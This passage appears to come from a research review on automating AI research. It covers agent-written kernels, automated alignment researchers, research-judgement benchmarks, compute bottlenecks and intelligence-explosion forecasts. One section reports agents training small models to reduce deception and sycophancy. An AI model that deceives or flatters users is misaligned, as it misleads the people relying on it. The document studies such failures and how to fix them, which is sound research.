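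For body tracking, the agents had no correct answers to compare against, so they had to judge for themselves whether their software worked. They sometimes made pictures of the results, as a scientist would, but mostly failed to notice errors or act on them. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are now several versions old, and newer ones may do better.

Preparing training data for a language model raises a similar problem, because nobody has a list of correct decisions for billions of pages. An agent could instead use the test scores of DataComp-LM's standard models to judge a filter, much as it would use running time to judge a kernel. Even the smallest trial takes 26 GPU-hours, so testing 100 filters would cost about $5,200 at $2 per GPU-hour. That is affordable, but it would take far longer than timing 100 kernels. The agent would also inherit the tests' weaknesses,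 such as favoring pages that resemble exam questions.

### Research with a score and without one

Anthropic has given agents research problems that have a clear score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. A method's score is the share of the performance gap it closes between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, nine agents working in parallel reached 97% on one chat dataset after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

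*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended this approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Agents proposed training methods and data, tested them on public benchmarks and revised them. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. The methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

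The comparison was with ideas from 28 experienced researchers, so some of the agents' advantage may come from being able to test and revise their ideas many times. But they would also have that advantage in real research.

Models do much worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this judgment on pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers compared the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs on which they felt confident. Claude Fable 5 agreed with their preferred choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for an experienced researcher and 50% for guessing.

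With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on Fable's score is about ten points. Fable was therefore probably worse than the researchers and may have been little better than guessing.

The test measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* also objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable did little reasoning and could not search the web. More time might help both the people and Fable.

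### Is checking the new limit?

These results suggest that as automation improves, progress is limited by whatever is hardest to check. An agent can try hundreds of kernels overnight because a program compares them, while a research proposal may take months to test. If this is right, people will probably spend more of their time choosing problems and designing tests, as they did in several of these projects.

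But agents also fail at things that are easy to check, and existing tests could have caught many of their mistakes. In InfraDev, 48% of the submissions that Deng and colleagues analysed had structural errors, such as code that crashed or did not fit the rest of the program. Fewer than 2% of the checks that agents wrote for themselves measured memory, time or communication, although all three are easy to measure. In Infrathon, one model compared 20 versions of a kernel before detecting that every run had used the same saved version, so it had to repeat the comparison.

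Long tasks are a separate difficulty. In the neuroscience study, agents that could build a stage in isolation often failed at the same stage when they had to build the whole pipeline. Horstmann and colleagues judged three of the stages independently of the earlier ones, so earlier errors cannot explain the decline in those three. The agents seem to have had trouble keeping track of a large task, even with detailed instructions for each part.

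Computing power still matters too. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, built a system that enters old Kaggle data-science competitions. An agent with one GPU may test only 1 to 20 solutions a day when each requires training a large model, so they ran eight GPUs in parallel. Earlier agents had got worse during long searches because their solutions were scored inconsistently, though the cause had appeared to be fitting the practice data too closely. When the team scored every solution on the same hidden examples, results kept improving, from better than about 81.5% of human entries after 24 hours to 83.1% after 72. Ordinary engineering was enough to remove this limit on checking solutions.

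AI can do some of that engineering. The agent that wrote InfraDev's extra tests found gaps the original developers had left, and another model caught rule violations in Infrathon. But the InfraDev agent had the developers' finished solution, which it used to confirm that each new test accepted correct code. No such solution exists for a new design or an open research question, so people would need another way to check whether the test was right.

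## What should forecasters conclude about the speed of progress?

Most forecasts of AI progress multiply the rate at which training compute grows by the rate at which the compute needed for a given result falls. If laboratories use five times as much compute each year and need a third as much for the same result, "effective compute" grows 15-fold a year. Forecasters then extend the past relationship between effective compute and test scores.

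Forecasters usually call the second factor algorithmic progress, but it also includes better data. If they start from the number of chips a laboratory will own, rather than the number of operations it will perform, it includes better kernels too. These parts differ in how much more they can contribute. Olmo 3's pretraining ran at about 41% of the chips' top speed, so better kernels could speed up such a run by at most 2.4 times. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that filtering web text is also a one-time gain, while companies can keep buying or building new training environments. The calculation does not include tests, although they affect how many good changes developers keep. A forecaster who extends a threefold yearly gain into the future assumes that new sources of progress will replace those that run out.

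The calculation also treats the two factors as independent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues to show how much efficiency gains depend on the level of compute. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold when measured at each year's actual level of compute, but only 155-fold at a constant 10<sup>18</sup> operations. Forecasters who expect compute growth to slow should therefore probably expect slower algorithmic progress too.

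### A slow step in the research cycle

Suppose that running experiments takes 30% of the research cycle and cannot be sped up, while AI makes everything else ten times faster. The cycle then takes 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37 times as long as before, so research goes 1/0.37 ≈ 2.7 times faster. Experiments now take up 81% of the cycle. Another tenfold speed-up of the rest would raise the overall speed-up only to about 3.3 times.

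The answer changes if AI can replace part of the slow step. A researcher who chooses experiments well and stops the bad ones early needs to run fewer experiments. If half the experiments become unnecessary, research goes 1/(0.15 + 0.07) ≈ 4.5 times faster.

Economists describe this kind of replacement with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

speed = (aK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − a)L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

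Here K is compute, the computing power available for experiments, and L is labour, the thinking that people or AI systems do, both relative to today. The weight a reflects how much research depends on compute. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input replaces the other. If labour becomes 10% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by about 7% when σ is 0.7. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K<sup>a</sup>L<sup>1−a</sup>.

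The research cycle above is the case where a = 0.3 and σ = 0.5. Keeping that weight and holding computing power fixed gives these speeds, relative to today:

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 14 | 20 |
| 0.83 | 4.5 | 41 | 410 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 126 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 6.6 | 560 | No limit |

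If the elasticity is below 1, fixed hardware puts a ceiling on the speed of research, no matter how many AI researchers a laboratory runs. A forecaster who observes a modest speed-up today learns little about that ceiling, because with ten times the thinking, the speed-ups in the last five rows differ by a factor of only 2.4. The ceiling also depends on the weight, which nobody has measured well. With equal weights for the two inputs, it falls from 20 to 6 at an elasticity of 0.71, and from 410 to 32 at 0.83.

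### Conflicting estimates of the elasticity

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity for AI research from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Its two models give incompatible answers from the same data. The first uses compute and labour as inputs and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour easily replaces compute. The second uses labour and the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, and gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace such experiments at all.

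The two answers differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while large experiments became more expensive. The companies responded to cheap compute by using far more of it per employee, which makes compute and labor look interchangeable. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that an experiment near that size cost more each year, even on cheaper chips.

The second estimate is especially weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training in every year. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments, whose effect they wanted to measure, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate badly wrong. By contrast, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments in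 2024 and only 10% for final training runs.

Most estimates of elasticity from the wider economy fall below 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a range equivalent to elasticities of 0.45 to 0.87, including about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. These estimates usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two. Automated AI research could change that ratio by a factor of thousands, and the automated workers might become smarter as well as more numerous. Forethought therefore favours a value between 0.83 and 1, an informed guess based partly on conversations with AI researchers.

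### Could AI research accelerate on fixed hardware?

In a "software intelligence explosion", AI systems improve AI software, the better software does more research, and progress keeps accelerating without more chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

The standard test uses the returns to research, r, defined so that doubling all the research done so far makes software 2<sup>r</sup> times as efficient. Progress can accelerate when r is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of published papers to represent research effort and obtained central estimates above 1 for language models and computer vision. But they also estimate that compute accounts for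 about two-thirds of AI companies' research spending. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 1 and only labour can grow, the effective returns fall to a third of r, which puts all their estimates below 1.

Forethought's best answer is that research needs experiments rather than compute itself. When software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability on the same chips. Sceptics reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and better software does not increase their number. Forethought points out that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the previous decade, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This argument is good if the measured progress came from new ideas, but much weaker if most of it came from running a few scale-dependent ideas on ever more compute,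 as Gundlach and colleagues found.

Scale dependence can also support the case for acceleration. Forethought's notes suggest that larger computers may open up groups of algorithms that are useless at today's scale, so there might be far more to discover in an acceleration that began at 10<sup>32</sup> operations than in one that began at 10<sup>27</sup>. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that researchers may have found mostly scale-dependent methods because they expected compute to keep growing. If growth stopped, they would have more reason to look for methods that work on fixed hardware, though nobody knows how many exist.

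Time may also limit progress. Trammell (2026) notes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that some experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones, and that a million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work. Standard models allow progress to become arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. In Trammell's version, the tools for dividing and combining work must also improve, and if they don't, an acceleration may be slower or may not happen.

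Recent estimates fall close to the threshold for a lasting acceleration in AI progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per chip on those tasks. A lasting acceleration requires both to improve fast enough. This happened in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and work per chip was the tighter limit in 80%. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability, and his model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, which are the sceptics' main concern.

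*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with AI after a 16-point rise, which comes to about 9% per point and is probably an overestimate.

However, the 15% threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If they become ten times as efficient, as Anson Ho more recently guessed, and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7% and the conclusion reverses. The calculation is too sensitive to this assumption to settle the question.

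The two sides differ less in their forecasts than in their arguments. Forethought put the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain within a year, on fixed hardware, at 10–40%. Ho expects strong compute bottlenecks, but he still gave a gain of that size about a 15% chance in his 2026 article for Epoch AI.

### Experiments since 2025

Ho and Whitfill concluded in November 2025 that more analysis of historical data would add little, and called for experiments instead. They suggested giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets, isolating the effect of data, and checking whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Patel and Han's comparison of old and new datasets is one attempt to isolate the effect of data, though only for small models.

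*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is the closest test of whether thinking can replace compute. It gave AI models and human experts eight research problems, such as choosing pretraining data. They proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran every experiment on a single H100, for up to 40 GPU-hours. The best human attempt needed 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). In the research cycle above, a saving of that size would shrink the slow step from 30% to 13%, and research would go 5 times faster instead of 2.7.

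This advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The models' final scores have grown much more steadily, doubling relative to the experts' about every 15 months. The recent jump is therefore mostly in how soon models reach a good result, rather than in how good their final result is. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new component in any of the model or human solutions they classified.

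The tasks were also unusually easy to score. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models, and the models' compute advantage fell by about half. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, but we would expect it if the lack of a good test slows research.

Two other experiments from 2026 found that agents lacked good ideas about what to try. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) moved OpenAI's Codex agent to faster GPUs, and the average review score of its papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), an agent used 14 million extra tokens of reasoning and context to refine its first strategy instead of finding a better one, and its result on a mathematics contest improved by only one problem. If judgement is improving as quickly as *TasteVal* suggests, this limit may soon matter less, and computing power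 will matter more.

A single parameter can move a forecast by more than a year. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, a well-known model of AI timelines, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skill on one GPU grows at the same rate as skill at frontier research.

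### What a fast trend can hide

Recent progress has been fast. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score on its index had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November it scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above the record GPT-6 Astra had set about two months earlier. At the earlier rate, the record would have risen a little over two points in that time. GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied the new record. But two models are a small sample, and scores on the index can change after publication. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 in September, but by November its score was 169.

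The index also cannot show where the progress came from. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a relationship in which ten times as much training compute adds about 15 points, so a gain of 14 points a year corresponds to effective compute growing about 8.6-fold a year. If training compute grew fivefold, everything else contributed a factor of only 1.7. If training compute doubled, everything else contributed a factor of 4.3. Both cases produce the same gain on the index, but they imply very different futures if the supply of chips slows.

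Progress can also be fast under a tight constraint if the scarce input is itself growing fast. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If research output depended only on computing capacity, it would grow at the same rate, and extra researchers would add nothing. Progress would look rapid until the growth in chips slowed.

### Which constraint is binding?

Forecasters can learn more by watching how progress responds when one input changes and the others do not.

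| Possible constraint | What we would see if it were binding |
|---|---|
| Computing power for experiments | Doubling a team's compute helps much more than doubling its staff |
| Kernels and other chip software | Neglected designs start to win soon after agents write good kernels for them |
| Data | Old model designs improve sharply when developers train them on new data |
| Tests | Benchmark scores rise much faster than the quality of real work |
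| Research judgement | Extra chips and reasoning produce more experiments but no better results |
| Time and coordination | Adding agents barely shortens a project, while faster chips do |

Forecasters can test the first row by looking at laboratories with few chips. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Compute for experiments is probably not the main limit if such companies keep pace through their own discoveries, but it may well be if they do so mainly by training on the answers of larger models.

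How companies divide their compute could give an earlier warning. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that companies could keep enlarging their training runs for a year or two after their supply of chips slows, by giving training a larger share of their compute. Headline models would keep growing while the compute left for experiments shrank, and the effect on new ideas might appear only later.

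AI companies hold most of the useful figures, but some would be easy to collect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same small training problem for a fixed time, to find how many agents it takes before adding more stops helping.
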